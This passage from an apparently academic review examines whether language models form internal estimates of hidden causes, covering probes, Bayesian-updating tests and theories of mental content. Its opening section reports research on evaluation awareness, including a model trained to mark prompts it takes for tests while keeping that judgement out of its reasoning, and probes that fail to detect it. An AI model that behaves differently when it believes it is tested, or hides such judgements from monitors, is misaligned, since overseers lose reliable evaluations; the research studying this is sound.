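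In another experiment, the team trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations for the original prompts and tested it on altered versions of held-out prompts. The probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, while the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 0.575 to as low as 0.338. The researchers conclude that the changes disrupted the model's answers but not its representation. However, each alteration added the same passage to every prompt and kept the original words, so a probe that had learned the typical wording of each group would also have kept a high score. Two of the three passages told the model it was being tested. Most of the lost accuracy came from ordinary prompts that the model now labelled as tests, which is a reasonable response to that statement.

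Donnelly and colleagues came closer to testing whether a model combines layout with other evidence. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on invented documents about models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they take a prompt for a test. They then trained it to keep using the sign without discussing tests in its reasoning. The sign labels each prompt independently of where the prompt came from. The table shows how often the sign appeared.

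| Condition | Exam questions (MMLU) | Harmful requests (HarmBench) | Real conversations (WildChat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No statement about the setting | 99.7% | 5.0% | 14.8% |
| Prompt states that this is an evaluation | 99.9% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Prompt states that this is not an evaluation | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Steered towards evaluation | 99.9% | 40.8% | 37.5% |
| Steered towards deployment | 90.6% | 0.2% | 0.9% |

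Without a statement about the setting, the sign mostly followed the form of the questions, but a clear statement overrode the form. If the sign had detected only layout, it would have kept marking the exam questions regardless of the statement. It therefore behaves more like an estimate that uses several kinds of evidence, although its link to tests came from special training.

Existing probes could not reliably recover this estimate. Donnelly and colleagues built ten probes using the original Qwen model and applied them to the trained one before the sign appeared. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four sets of prompts, and was close to chance on two of them. Probes built from explicit statements about the setting had medians between 0.45 and 0.56. One of these reached 0.931 on a set of reasoning problems, but the opening word of the prompt predicted the sign better on that set,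 at 0.973.

Adding the same direction at six layers had a clear effect, as the last two rows of the table show. A direction can therefore influence the model's response even when its normal activity reveals little about how the model has classified a prompt. The model may ordinarily rely on other cues that affect the output through different pathways.

### Users and speakers

The same difficulty affects probes for a user's traits. Chen and colleagues (2024) reported that probes could read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, compared these results with those of a classifier that saw only short sequences from the text of the conversations, which scored 0.92 to 0.98.

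Garg treats the text classifier's score as a floor and the best possible score as a ceiling, and asks how much of the gap a probe recovers:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For example, if the floor is 0.95 and the ceiling is 1, a probe accuracy of 0.96 recovers only 20% of the gap. The same calculation supports the original finding for Othello. A classifier that was given who had placed each disc but ignored captures scored 0.81, while the probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" scored 0.99.

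The user probes could hardly show anything similar, because Chen and colleagues' conversations were role-plays written to reveal the trait. The probe results therefore cannot establish whether the model forms an estimate of the user. Conversations from a new source would allow a better test. When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations generated by GPT-3.5, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 on conversations from Llama-2-Chat, which leaves more room for a probe to do better.

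Later studies have looked at more indirect evidence about users, but they prompt the model to infer the users' traits. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) trained probes for age, gender, race and socioeconomic status on the activations that followed users' introductions. After each introduction, the study added the opening words of a sentence stating the user's trait. The probes can therefore show what a model infers when the text calls for it, but not whether it would infer the trait while answering an unrelated question.

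*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) traces such an inference through individual neurons. In one example, a user describes going to the gym and lifting heavy weights, and the model has to fill in the user's gender in a Wikipedia-style information box. The researchers call the dataset relatively contrived because they needed the model to output its guess as a token. This makes it easier to follow how the evidence leads to the answer, but it also makes the guess a next-token prediction, like the parent's value in the common-cause experiment.

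Chat software inserts markers that identify whether a passage comes from the user, the assistant or a tool, so a model usually doesn't have to infer the speaker. These markers can affect what probes find. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* reports a much higher best probe score for GPT-OSS-20B with the default chat format than with two alternatives. Donnelly and colleagues found that their probes worked best at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. A probe that appears to detect the speaker's role may only be detecting such a marker. To test whether a model infers the speaker, an experimenter would have to remove the markers or make them misleading, then check whether the activations still followed the true source of the words.

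## What behaviour shows about coherence and updating

Researchers can also study a model's estimates without looking inside it. They ask about the same unknown in many ways and check whether the answers are consistent with a single estimate. They can then add evidence and check whether the answers change as Bayes's rule requires. These methods also work on commercial models whose activations are not public.

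### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine models in three settings. In the medical setting, the model reads a patient's profile, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second setting, it reads a transcript of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out each other's hidden roles, and the unknown is whether a particular player is a werewolf. In the forecasting setting, it reads the materials of a social science experiment, and the unknown is whether condition A produces a higher average response than condition B.

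There were 500 cases in each setting, and Smolin and Wilder asked for 16 answers about each case:

- one numerical probability
- two judgments of likelihood on five-point scales
- one plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient
- four decisions with a stated probability threshold
- four bets with stated payoffs
- four decisions with stated costs for each kind of mistake.

The thresholds, bets and costs were matched to one another. Suppose a bet wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. If the probability of disease is p, the expected gain is 9p − (1 − p) = 10p − 1, which is positive when p is above 10%. The bet therefore calls for the same choice as an instruction to screen anyone whose risk is at least 10%, or a statement that missing a case costs nine times as much as screening a healthy person.

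Smolin and Wilder then assume that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case. For each yes-or-no question they fit

log-odds of a yes = a + b × log-odds of z,

where each question has its own a and b, and b is positive, so a higher z always makes a yes more likely. The numerical probability sets the scale, because the model's stated probability must equal z on average. Once z is fixed, the 16 answers must be independent, so z has to account for everything they have in common. Without such restrictions the test would be empty, since a single number can encode any behaviour if the curves may take any shape. Smolin and Wilder draw on *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) for the conditions that the choices of an approximately rational agent should meet.

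To predict answers to new instructions, they use a version that includes the stated threshold t:

log-odds of a yes = α + β × (log-odds of z − log-odds of t).

Suppose α is 0 and β is 3, and a model's judgments of likelihood for one patient imply a z of 0.15. The odds for 0.15 are 0.176, and the odds for a 10% threshold are 0.111, so their ratio is 1.59. Multiplying the difference in log-odds by 3 is the same as cubing this ratio, which gives odds of about 4 to 1. The predicted probability that the model will screen the patient is therefore 0.80.

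| Stated threshold | Equivalent bet | Predicted probability of a yes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Win 19 or lose 1 | 0.97 |
| 10% | Win 9 or lose 1 | 0.80 |
| 20% | Win 4 or lose 1 | 0.26 |
| 33.3% | Win 2 or lose 1 | 0.04 |

With a larger β, the model would come closer to a strict rule of saying yes whenever z is above the threshold.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the curves on 80% of the cases and tested them on the rest. They inferred z from the three judgments of likelihood and predicted the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, concordance (AUROC extended to answers with more than two values) was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models scored much lower. Their answers still tended to rise with z, but weakly and noisily. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves did not improve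 the predictions.

The predictions also carried over to new conditions. The researchers fitted the formula to two of the three framings (thresholds, bets and costs) and predicted choices in the third, then did the same across three settings. For the most capable models, AUROC stayed close to 1 and the formula explained about 60% to 80% of the variation. Predictions were considerably less accurate for weaker models. These models often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing, though risk aversion could also produce this pattern. The difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined.

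Smolin and Wilder dropped any case in which a program could not read all 16 answers. This removed 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B but less than 1% of the cases for the two GPT-5.6 models, so the comparison between models may overstate how well some of the weaker ones do.

The test also covers one unknown at a time, so it cannot show whether a model's estimates of related claims fit together. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) use a classic check for this, the Dutch book, in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. If someone gives one outcome a probability of 0.6 and the only alternative 0.5, a bookmaker can sell them a bet on each outcome for a total of 1.10. Exactly one bet pays out 1, so they lose 0.10 whatever happens. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* argues that a decision maker can still "truthfully" hold beliefs that break the rules of probability, in the sense of acting on them.

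### Unknown facts and causes of the text

Only some of these unknowns are hidden causes of what the model reads. The clearest case is Werewolf, because a player's role shapes what they say and how they vote. Even there, some transcripts contain little evidence about roles. In a sample game that Smolin and Wilder publish, the model plays Alex and has to judge whether Jamie, who has not spoken yet, is a werewolf. Two of the six players whose roles Alex doesn't know are werewolves, so the obvious estimate is one third.

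The kidney patients' profiles mostly list risk factors, such as age and diabetes. The disease may have affected a few entries, such as high blood pressure, but it did not produce the profiles. An experiment's result cannot have caused the materials, which existed first. Success in these two settings shows that a model makes coherent estimates of unknown facts, a broader ability than tracking where a text came from.

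Smolin and Wilder also tested how far an estimate depends on the model's own reasoning. For 30 cases in each setting, they had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five pieces of reasoning per case, then drew five probabilities after each piece. About half of the variation among the 25 answers to a case came from differences in the reasoning, so the estimate depends on the text the model has just written as well as on its weights.

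### The martingale test

A model with coherent estimates may still update them badly when it sees evidence. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested updating with data whose order carries no information, such as tosses of one coin. In their example, a company testing a headache drug has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to make up the other 50. The model's forecast for the next patient, averaged over many made-up completions, should stay the same, because the model has learned nothing new about the drug. This requirement is called the martingale property.

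The earlier coin formula, (k + 1)/(n + 2), satisfies it. After three heads in four tosses, the forecast for heads is 4/6, or 0.667. If the observer imagines one more toss, it comes up heads with probability 2/3, which raises the forecast to 5/7, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 4/7. The average is

2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3,

the same as before. A model that moved to 0.75 after an imagined head and 0.60 after an imagined tail would average 0.70, so it would have become more confident of heads without any new evidence. Falck and colleagues call this an "introspective hallucination".

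They tested Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models, up to GPT-4 on some tasks. Given 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the expected range when they continued the sequence for 25 steps, with GPT-4 the main exception, but violations were more frequent over 100 steps. On numbers drawn from a normal distribution, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main comparison, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 failed on short texts about patients' symptoms. The researchers also checked whether the models' uncertainty shrank at the right rate as they saw more data. GPT-3 and Mistral came close, while Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 became certain too slowly. The researchers concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

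That conclusion holds for exact Bayesian inference about an unchanging source. But Falck and colleagues point out that long continuations magnify small errors. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of going wrong within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. A model can also fail the test while doing Bayesian inference, if it assumes that the source changes. In Mess3, the process with three slowly changing states, an ideal observer who has seen one A gives A a probability of about 0.67 as the next token but only about 1/3 as a token far in the future. The order of tokens matters in most text, so a language model may reasonably allow for a changing source. Failing the test therefore shows that the model does not treat the tosses as coming from one fixed coin, but it may still be drawing inferences about some other kind of source.

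*LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that the violations rule out an exact match with Bayesian prediction, but argues that a model's forecasts can remain close to the Bayesian ones. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) refines the test by reading the model's probabilities directly, so that chance variation between samples is not mistaken for a change in the model's estimate.

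*Martingale Score* (2025) applies the same principle to reasoning. Suppose a model gives a claim a probability of 0.7 and, after reasoning about it, ends at 0.8 on average. A Bayesian who expected to end at 0.8 would have started there. The score therefore measures how well a model's initial probability predicts the direction of its change. A strong positive link means that reasoning tends to strengthen the model's initial view.

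### Coin tosses and the weight of old evidence

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, reached a more favourable conclusion with models of up to 12 billion parameters. Before any tosses, every model they tested favoured heads. When told how often the coin landed on heads, a base model usually still gave heads a probability of 60% to 80%. Actual tosses helped more, and three were enough to improve the forecasts considerably, although some error remained even after 100.

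They then switched the coin's chance of heads from 75% to 25% after 50 tosses. The models' forecasts resembled those of an observer who gradually forgets earlier tosses. After each toss, this observer multiplies the running counts of heads and tails by a factor γ and adds the new result. Every toss counts equally if γ is 1, but if γ is 0.9, a toss loses a tenth of its remaining weight with each one that follows.

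| Model | Best-fitting γ | Most tosses the evidence can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |

The last column follows from γ, since the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ). Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the models' errors to poor starting assumptions and describe the updates as broadly Bayesian. That description fits the models with γ near 0.9, especially as the coin changed during the experiment. But a model with a γ of 0.31 updates badly, because it responds to little beyond the last toss or two.

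In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) presented 100 coin tosses, one at a time in conversation, to seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The models' forecasts usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the coins more clearly. But forecasts from smaller models often stayed too close to 0.5, while those from larger models often moved too far towards 0 or 1.

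Other tasks in the same study involve more lifelike hidden causes. In one, a model sees 50 film ratings from a user who belongs to one of four types, and has to predict the user's rating of another film. The correct forecast averages over the four types, weighted by their probabilities, as in the theory of Xie and colleagues. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their forecasts of the rating did not reliably improve. The models were bound to fall somewhat short of the Bayesian observer, because they saw only each type's average ratings and it had the full distributions.

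In another task, a patient who reports the "worst pain ever" may be critically ill or may tend to exaggerate. Larger models were better at recognising how patients tended to communicate, but they still rated moderately urgent cases too close to the extremes. A model can therefore give a good answer about a hidden cause but fail to use that information in its next answer.

### Which causes a model considers

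Bayesian updating starts from a prior, a set of possible causes with a probability for each. Xie and colleagues assume that a model's prior comes from its training data. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, using transformers trained on simple numerical problems. Each problem has a hidden list of eight weights. The transformer sees up to 16 examples, each with eight inputs and an output that is their weighted sum plus some noise, and has to predict the output for new inputs.

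The researchers varied the number of different rules in training and compared the network with two Bayesian observers, one that considers only the training rules and one that considers every possible rule. Suppose each rule has a single weight, the training rules were "multiply by 1" and "multiply by 3", and new examples follow "multiply by 5". The first observer would settle on 3, while the second would approach 5.

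With up to about 64 training rules, the network behaved like the first observer and did badly on new rules. With many more, it behaved more like the second. The turning point was between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. More training on the same rules made the network more like the first observer below that point and more like the second above it. Larger networks needed more rules to reach the turning point.

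"Non-Bayesian" in the paper's title means only that the network departs from the first observer, since the second also follows Bayes's rule, with a broader prior. The first observer would have achieved the lowest possible training loss, so the network generalised to new rules with slightly higher training loss. A network's inferences may thus include hidden causes that produced none of its training data, and a comparison with the true generator's posterior can miss this kind of inference.

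### Reasoning models

Models that write out their reasoning are now much better at updating on evidence. Filbry and colleagues tested models on invented classes of protein with random probabilities, so that memorised facts would not help. They gave the models the starting probabilities, then the results of experiments one by one. Models generally violated Bayes's rule when they answered without reasoning. Modern reasoning models computed the exact posterior and stayed consistent over more than ten results. When they could also run code, they closely approximated posteriors that have no exact formula.

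This agrees with the earlier finding that models weighted coin tosses almost correctly once they had written out the counts. It shows that current models can apply Bayes's rule when someone gives them the hypotheses and the probabilities. But the posterior then appears in the written text or in a program's memory, so the result is weaker evidence about whether a model's activations contain such an estimate while it reads an ordinary document.

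### Training a model to update

Researchers can also train models to update properly. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Qiu, Sha and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the flight-recommendation task described earlier. They trained one version of each model on the ideal Bayesian assistant's recommendations and another on users' choices.

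Tsvilodub and colleagues found that the advantage of copying the assistant, described earlier for Gemma, holds for all three base models. The version trained to copy the assistant even predicted users' choices better than the version trained to predict them, possibly because those choices are partly unpredictable. After four rounds of evidence, the ideal assistant still predicts only 81% of choices, so training on the choices often penalises a recommendation that was sensible at the time.

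The assistant's influence also shows in the models' mistakes. When the Gemma model trained on the assistant was wrong, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. The model trained on users' choices gave them 48% and 26% when it was wrong. Both models were overconfident, giving their preferred flight an average probability of more than 70%, compared with 46% for the assistant.

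The researchers then separated what a model encodes about the user from how well it uses that information. They decoded each model's beliefs with linear probes, which began to work at around layer 15, and put these beliefs into the assistant's exact rule for choosing a flight. If the model uses its beliefs well, the exact rule should barely improve its choices.

| Base model | Trained on | Agreement with the assistant, using decoded beliefs and the exact rule | Gain over the model's own recommendations |
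|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Assistant | 0.86 | 0.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Users' choices | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Assistant | 0.86 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Users' choices | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Assistant | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Users' choices | 0.74 | 0.06 |

In Gemma and Llama, the models trained on the assistant use nearly all the information the probes can read, while those trained on users' choices encode more than they use. Qwen does not fit this pattern, and editing its beliefs had almost no effect, so the study's conclusion that Bayesian training makes a model "as Bayesian as its beliefs allow" is supported mainly by the results from Gemma and Llama.

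Swapping belief vectors between the two Gemma models supports the same distinction. With vectors from the model trained on the assistant, the other model's accuracy after an edit rose from 52% to 61%. The reverse swap lowered the accuracy of the model trained on the assistant from 77% to 61%. Better beliefs therefore helped the weaker model but did not make up for its poorer use of them.

Another experiment restricted the attention of the Gemma model trained on the assistant, to test how it combines evidence. When each round could draw only on feedback from the round before, as in step-by-step updating, the model's agreement with the assistant fell from 84% to 56%. When the last round could draw directly on all earlier feedback but the earlier rounds could not build on one another, agreement fell only to 68%. The model seems to gather most of its evidence at once, as the theory allows for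 transformers, though both restrictions reduced its agreement with the assistant.

### What outputs leave open

A single number can predict a model's answers even if no single internal state produced them. In Smolin and Wilder's test, each of the 16 answers came from a separate prompt, and activations do not carry over between prompts. At best, the model worked out a similar estimate 16 times. The prompts also told the model to reason before answering, so it could write down a probability and compare it with the stated threshold. Some of the coherence may come from this written reasoning.

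A model could even have 16 unrelated rules for the 16 questions. If every rule depended on the patient's age, diabetes and blood pressure, the answers would rise and fall together, and one number would summarise them well. The successful predictions for new framings make this less likely, because the answers from unrelated rules would change at matching thresholds only by coincidence. Interpretationists, who hold that a system has whatever beliefs best explain its behaviour, would not need to rule out unrelated rules. Smolin and Wilder claim only that belief is a useful description for prediction, and accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that models believe anything. *BASIL* (2025), a study of how pressure to agree with users distorts models' updating, uses "belief" for the probabilities a model states and does not assume that they correspond to internal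 states.

Outputs can also conceal an estimate, because different beliefs often lead to the same choice. For example, an assistant might recommend the same cheap direct flight whether it estimated that the user cares only about price or that the user also dislikes stops. A model may also fail to use what it encodes. Probes of the activations of the Gemma model trained on users' choices revealed more about the users than its recommendations did.

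## Whether the states are about causes or only about tokens

A state that carries information about a hidden cause also carries information about the tokens a model has read and the tokens likely to follow. To call it an estimate of the cause rather than a record of past tokens or a forecast of future ones, we need an account of what determines a state's content, which is the philosophical term for what the state is about.

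The example of one cause and two effects shows the difficulty. Suppose the cause never appears in the text, each effect matches it with probability 0.8, and a network's state records the posterior over the cause after two effects. The state has three values, depending on whether the effects are both positive, both negative or mixed. The table gives the mutual information between this state and other variables.

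| Variable | Information the state carries about it |
|---|---|
| The two effects already seen | 1.58 bits |
| The hidden cause | 0.46 bits |
| A third effect, not yet seen | 0.14 bits |

A language model's activations depend on the hidden cause of a text only through its tokens, so a state can never carry more information about that cause than about the text the model has read. If a state were about whatever it correlated with most strongly, every state in a language model would be about tokens.

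### Information and causation

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine language models under the main theories that explain representation in terms of physical processes, and conclude that the models meet these theories' conditions. Their arguments give stronger support to the claim that models have representations than to any particular claim about what the models represent.

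Informational theories start from correlation. In Fred Dretske's strict version, a state carries the information that something is so only if the state, given some background conditions, makes it certain. The state in the example never makes the cause more than 94.1% probable, so by this standard it carries information about the effects but none about the cause. Othello-GPT's encoding of the board does better, because the moves fully determine the position. Looser versions require only that the state make something more probable. By that standard, the state in the example carries information about the cause, but also about the earlier and later tokens.

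Correlation also has trouble explaining when a state is in error. When both effects are positive, the cause is negative about 6% of the time. In these cases the state is wrong if it represents the cause as positive, but still right if it represents the two effects. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that theories based on information alone don't fully explain error and that they assign content to the wrong point in the causal chain.

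Causal theories hold that what a state is about depends on what produces it. A common objection is that cats never cause a language model's activations the way they cause a person's perceptions. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that cats cause text about cats, which causes the activations. The objection is weaker when the state is about the hidden causes of a text. People often write about coconuts when there are none nearby, but even a fictional story about a coconut has a real author whose aims and mood shaped the words.

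Causal theories still leave more than one candidate for what a network's state represents. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Dennis Stampe's example of a barometer, which represents a coming storm although neither causes the other. Falling air pressure causes both. A network's state is related to the next tokens in the same way, since the hidden cause produced the earlier tokens and will help produce the later ones. If a theory implies that the barometer represents the storm, it should also imply that the state represents the coming tokens.

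Goldstein and Levinstein take two further conditions from Jerry Fodor: a representation must affect what the system does, and it must do so in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. They cite the interventions on Othello-GPT for the first condition. For the second, they cite several studies of world models, including the belief geometry that Shai and colleagues found, though they acknowledge mixed evidence such as the inconsistent street maps. These conditions help to distinguish representations the system uses from correlations it doesn't use, but a state can meet both conditions whether it is about the cause or only about the tokens.

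### Matching structures

A map represents a town partly because distances on the paper correspond to distances between places. Structural theories apply this idea to internal states. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) examines to what extent it applies to a network that receives only text.

Structural matches are easy to find. By chance, distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this would explain nothing about the frog. Williams therefore also requires that the system's processing respond to the internal relations, and that its success at some task depend on how well those relations match the thing represented.

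The second requirement is hard to test because the world and the text often share a structure. For example, language models arrange colour words somewhat as people arrange the colours themselves. But writers also use the words for similar colours in similar contexts, so the models' arrangement may reflect only patterns of word use.

Belief geometry alone also cannot show whether a network represents beliefs about the generator or complete forecasts of future tokens. Experiments with Random-Random-XOR showed that a transformer's states can contain more than the next-token forecast. But an ideal belief about the state of the smallest generator also determines the probability of every possible future, so a map of those beliefs is also a map of complete forecasts.

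### The frog and the fly

Biologists and philosophers have long discussed a similar case in frogs. When a fly passes in front of a frog, the fly's image on the retina makes certain nerve cells fire, and the frog snaps. A passing shadow can produce the same image. The cells' firing correlates more closely with the retinal image than with the presence of flies, yet it seems natural to say that the cells detect flies and that a frog that snaps at a shadow has made a mistake. The problem of distal content is to explain why the cells represent something earlier in the causal chain, such as the fly, rather than the image.

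On teleological theories, what a state is about depends on its function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters of these theories usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for. Frogs snap at small dark moving things because such things were often flies, and flies fed the frogs' ancestors. Snapping at a shadow is therefore a failure even if the frog's nerve cells respond normally.

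Teleological theories disagree about what even an amphibian's prey detector represents. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* discusses whether such a detector represents prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. Karen Neander, whose view Goldstein and Levinstein describe, holds that a toad's detector represents small, dark, moving objects. Williams follows Nicholas Shea in giving the fly or its food value a larger role.

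Neander argues that a toad's perceptual state is about the object rather than the retinal image, because the toad responds to the image as a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse. The same reasoning suggests that a network's states are about the hidden cause rather than the tokens already read, if the network combines those tokens as a means of estimating the cause.

It is harder to rule out that the states are about future tokens, because the network estimates the cause in order to predict them. But a state's purpose need not be its content. A frog's detector exists to get food into the frog's stomach, and nobody says that it represents the future contents of the stomach. A network's state could likewise be about the writer even though its only use is to predict the writer's next word.

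### What gradient descent selects

Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is enough like natural selection to give a model's internal states functions. Gradient descent keeps weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection keeps traits that increase fitness. Goldstein and Levinstein see no reason why it should matter that mutations are random and weight changes are not. Their argument leaves open whether the function of a state is to track a cause of the input or only to reduce prediction error.

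Dretske's account of learning gives a way to put the question. On his early view, what a state represents depends on the information it carried at the end of the learning period, so the state can misrepresent things later. He later described learning as recruitment, in which a state gains control over behaviour because of what it indicates. For example, a dog may learn to run to the kitchen when it hears a tin being opened. Its internal response to the sound now makes it run because the sound is connected with food.

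To see what gradient descent recruits, suppose the first effect is positive, the network's state registers "positive", and the second effect comes next. The table shows how often each outcome occurs and how one training step affects the link between the state and a forecast of "positive".

| True cause | Second effect | Share of cases | State right about the cause? | Link after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
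| Positive | Positive | 64% | Yes | Stronger |
| Positive | Negative | 16% | Yes | Weaker |
| Negative | Positive | 4% | No | Stronger |
| Negative | Negative | 16% | No | Weaker |

Each step depends only on the token, so in a fifth of cases it weakens the link although the state was right about the cause, or strengthens it although the state was wrong. The frog's case is different, because the frog gets its reward from the fly itself and gains nothing from a shadow.

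Over many steps, however, the link grows because the second effect is positive 68% of the time. If the two effects did not share a cause, the figure would be 50% and the link would not grow. An explanation of why the state proved useful therefore includes the cause, just as an explanation of the frog's detector includes flies, even though the loss has no term for the cause and biological fitness has no term for flies. Gradient descent selects the state for prediction on a theory that looks at individual rewards, but arguably for tracking the cause on a theory that looks at why the state succeeded overall.

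The case depends on the network having a separate state that estimates the cause. A network that stored the 68% association directly would receive the same training signal but would have no state with the function of estimating the cause. The training objective therefore cannot establish whether the states are about causes or only about tokens without evidence about the mechanism. The joint dependency intervention provides some of that evidence, since a single edit to the supposed estimate changed two forecasts in roughly the way a common cause requires.

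Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, draw a related distinction between proximate and ultimate functions. A language model's proximate function is to predict the next token, but this can give rise to an ultimate function that concerns the world. They suggest that Othello-GPT has the ultimate function of predicting legal moves on a board, because learning the rules of the game is the most efficient way to lower its loss. They are more tentative about this than about models trained on human ratings. Evidence that Othello-GPT relies on many local rules weakens the argument that it learned the rules of the game more than the argument that it represents the board, which it does encode and use.

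Williams is more cautious about pre-training. Suppose Poland moved its capital from Warsaw to Kraków but few people had heard. A model trained only to predict text would still succeed by completing "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw", since most writers would write that. A model whose task was to give true answers would fail if it gave the same completion. The example is evidence against the view that the pre-trained model's states have the function of tracking the capital, but they could still have the function of tracking the writer. The writers' mistaken belief is a more immediate cause of the text than the actual capital is, and "Warsaw" correctly predicts what someone with that belief would write.

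### The free-energy principle

Karl Friston's free-energy principle, developed as a general theory of the brain, holds that an organism's internal states encode beliefs about the hidden causes of its sensations. In this theory, a boundary called a Markov blanket separates the organism from its surroundings. The world affects the organism through sensory states, and the organism affects the world through active states. The theory also holds that an organism can survive only if it keeps its sensations within an expected range.

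The central quantity is the free energy,

F = Σ q(s) log[q(s) / p(s, o)] = D(q(s) ‖ p(s | o)) − log p(o).

Here o is a sensation, s is a possible hidden cause, and q(s) is the belief about s that the internal states encode. The generative model p gives the probability of each combination of cause and sensation. D measures how far the belief is from the posterior p(s | o), and is zero only when they are equal. The last term, −log p(o), is the surprise of the sensation. Since D is never negative, free energy is never less than surprise.

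In the common-cause example, a positive first effect has probability 0.5, so its surprise is 0.693 nats. If the organism assigns the posterior probability, 0.8, to the cause being positive, its free energy is also 0.693 nats. If it keeps its belief at 0.5, its free energy is 0.916 nats. Reducing free energy therefore moves the belief towards the posterior.

The language-model training loss, −log p(next token | earlier tokens), adds up over a document to −log p(document), the surprise of the whole text. This sum corresponds to the last term of the free-energy formula, and nothing in it corresponds to q(s), the belief about causes. A transformer computes the surprise directly, not through a bound that contains q(s).

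A theorist can still treat the activations as q(s), but must first choose a set of hidden causes. The three-state and four-state programs for the Zero-One-Random process give every text the same surprise, so the loss does not determine which to choose. In the theory of organisms, *A tale of two densities* likewise stresses that an organism's generative model is distinct from the generative process that produces its sensations. The formula defines beliefs about the causes in the model, and showing that these match the causes in the world requires further argument.

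### Learning without acting

An organism can reduce free energy by changing its beliefs or by acting to change its sensations. For example, someone who expects to be warm can revise the expectation or put on a coat. Active inference is named for the second route. *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) compares an agent's predictions of its sensations with a language model's predictions of text, but notes that an agent also acts to make its predictions come true. During pre-training, a language model cannot change the text it receives.

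Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues (2024) hold in *Generating meaning* that organisms and generative AI differ fundamentally. Organisms have to predict and control the sensory effects of their own actions, so they constantly test their models by intervening in the world. They argue that genuine understanding requires this testing, which the passive models of generative AI lack.

The argument is strongest for knowledge of cause and effect. As the earlier example of X and Y showed, an agent that can set X can learn something about causal direction that watching alone would not reveal. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) similarly argues that prediction needs no grounding in the world, but learning about causes needs interaction. A passive reader can still learn from reports of other people's interventions.

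Tracking the current state of a familiar process is a different task, and networks can learn it without acting. The common-cause networks learned to estimate a cause this way, and Othello-GPT learned to track a board.

It is also doubtful that action alone solves the problem of distal content. The result of an action reaches an agent as another sensation, so an agent might learn only which sensations follow which movements. *Neural representation in active inference*, by Pezzulo, D'Amato and colleagues, says that active inference allows for organisms whose models only predict the outcomes of actions and for organisms whose models reconstruct the surroundings.

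Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, see the difference between language models and organisms as one of degree. They compare training with perception and a model's outputs with active states. The outputs affect the world when people publish them, follow the plans in them or feed them into other software, but models lack a fast way for those effects to return to them. At the time, developers trained a new generation of models only about once a year, and the effects of earlier outputs mostly played no part in the training.

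They describe three ways in which developers could close the loop, from slowest to fastest. A model's published text could enter its successor's training data, developers could fine-tune a model on its conversations, or a model could learn continuously from users' responses. The theory predicts that models would then begin to reduce prediction error by changing the world to fit their predictions. This prediction is about agency, and a faster loop would not by itself show that the states of existing models are about causes.

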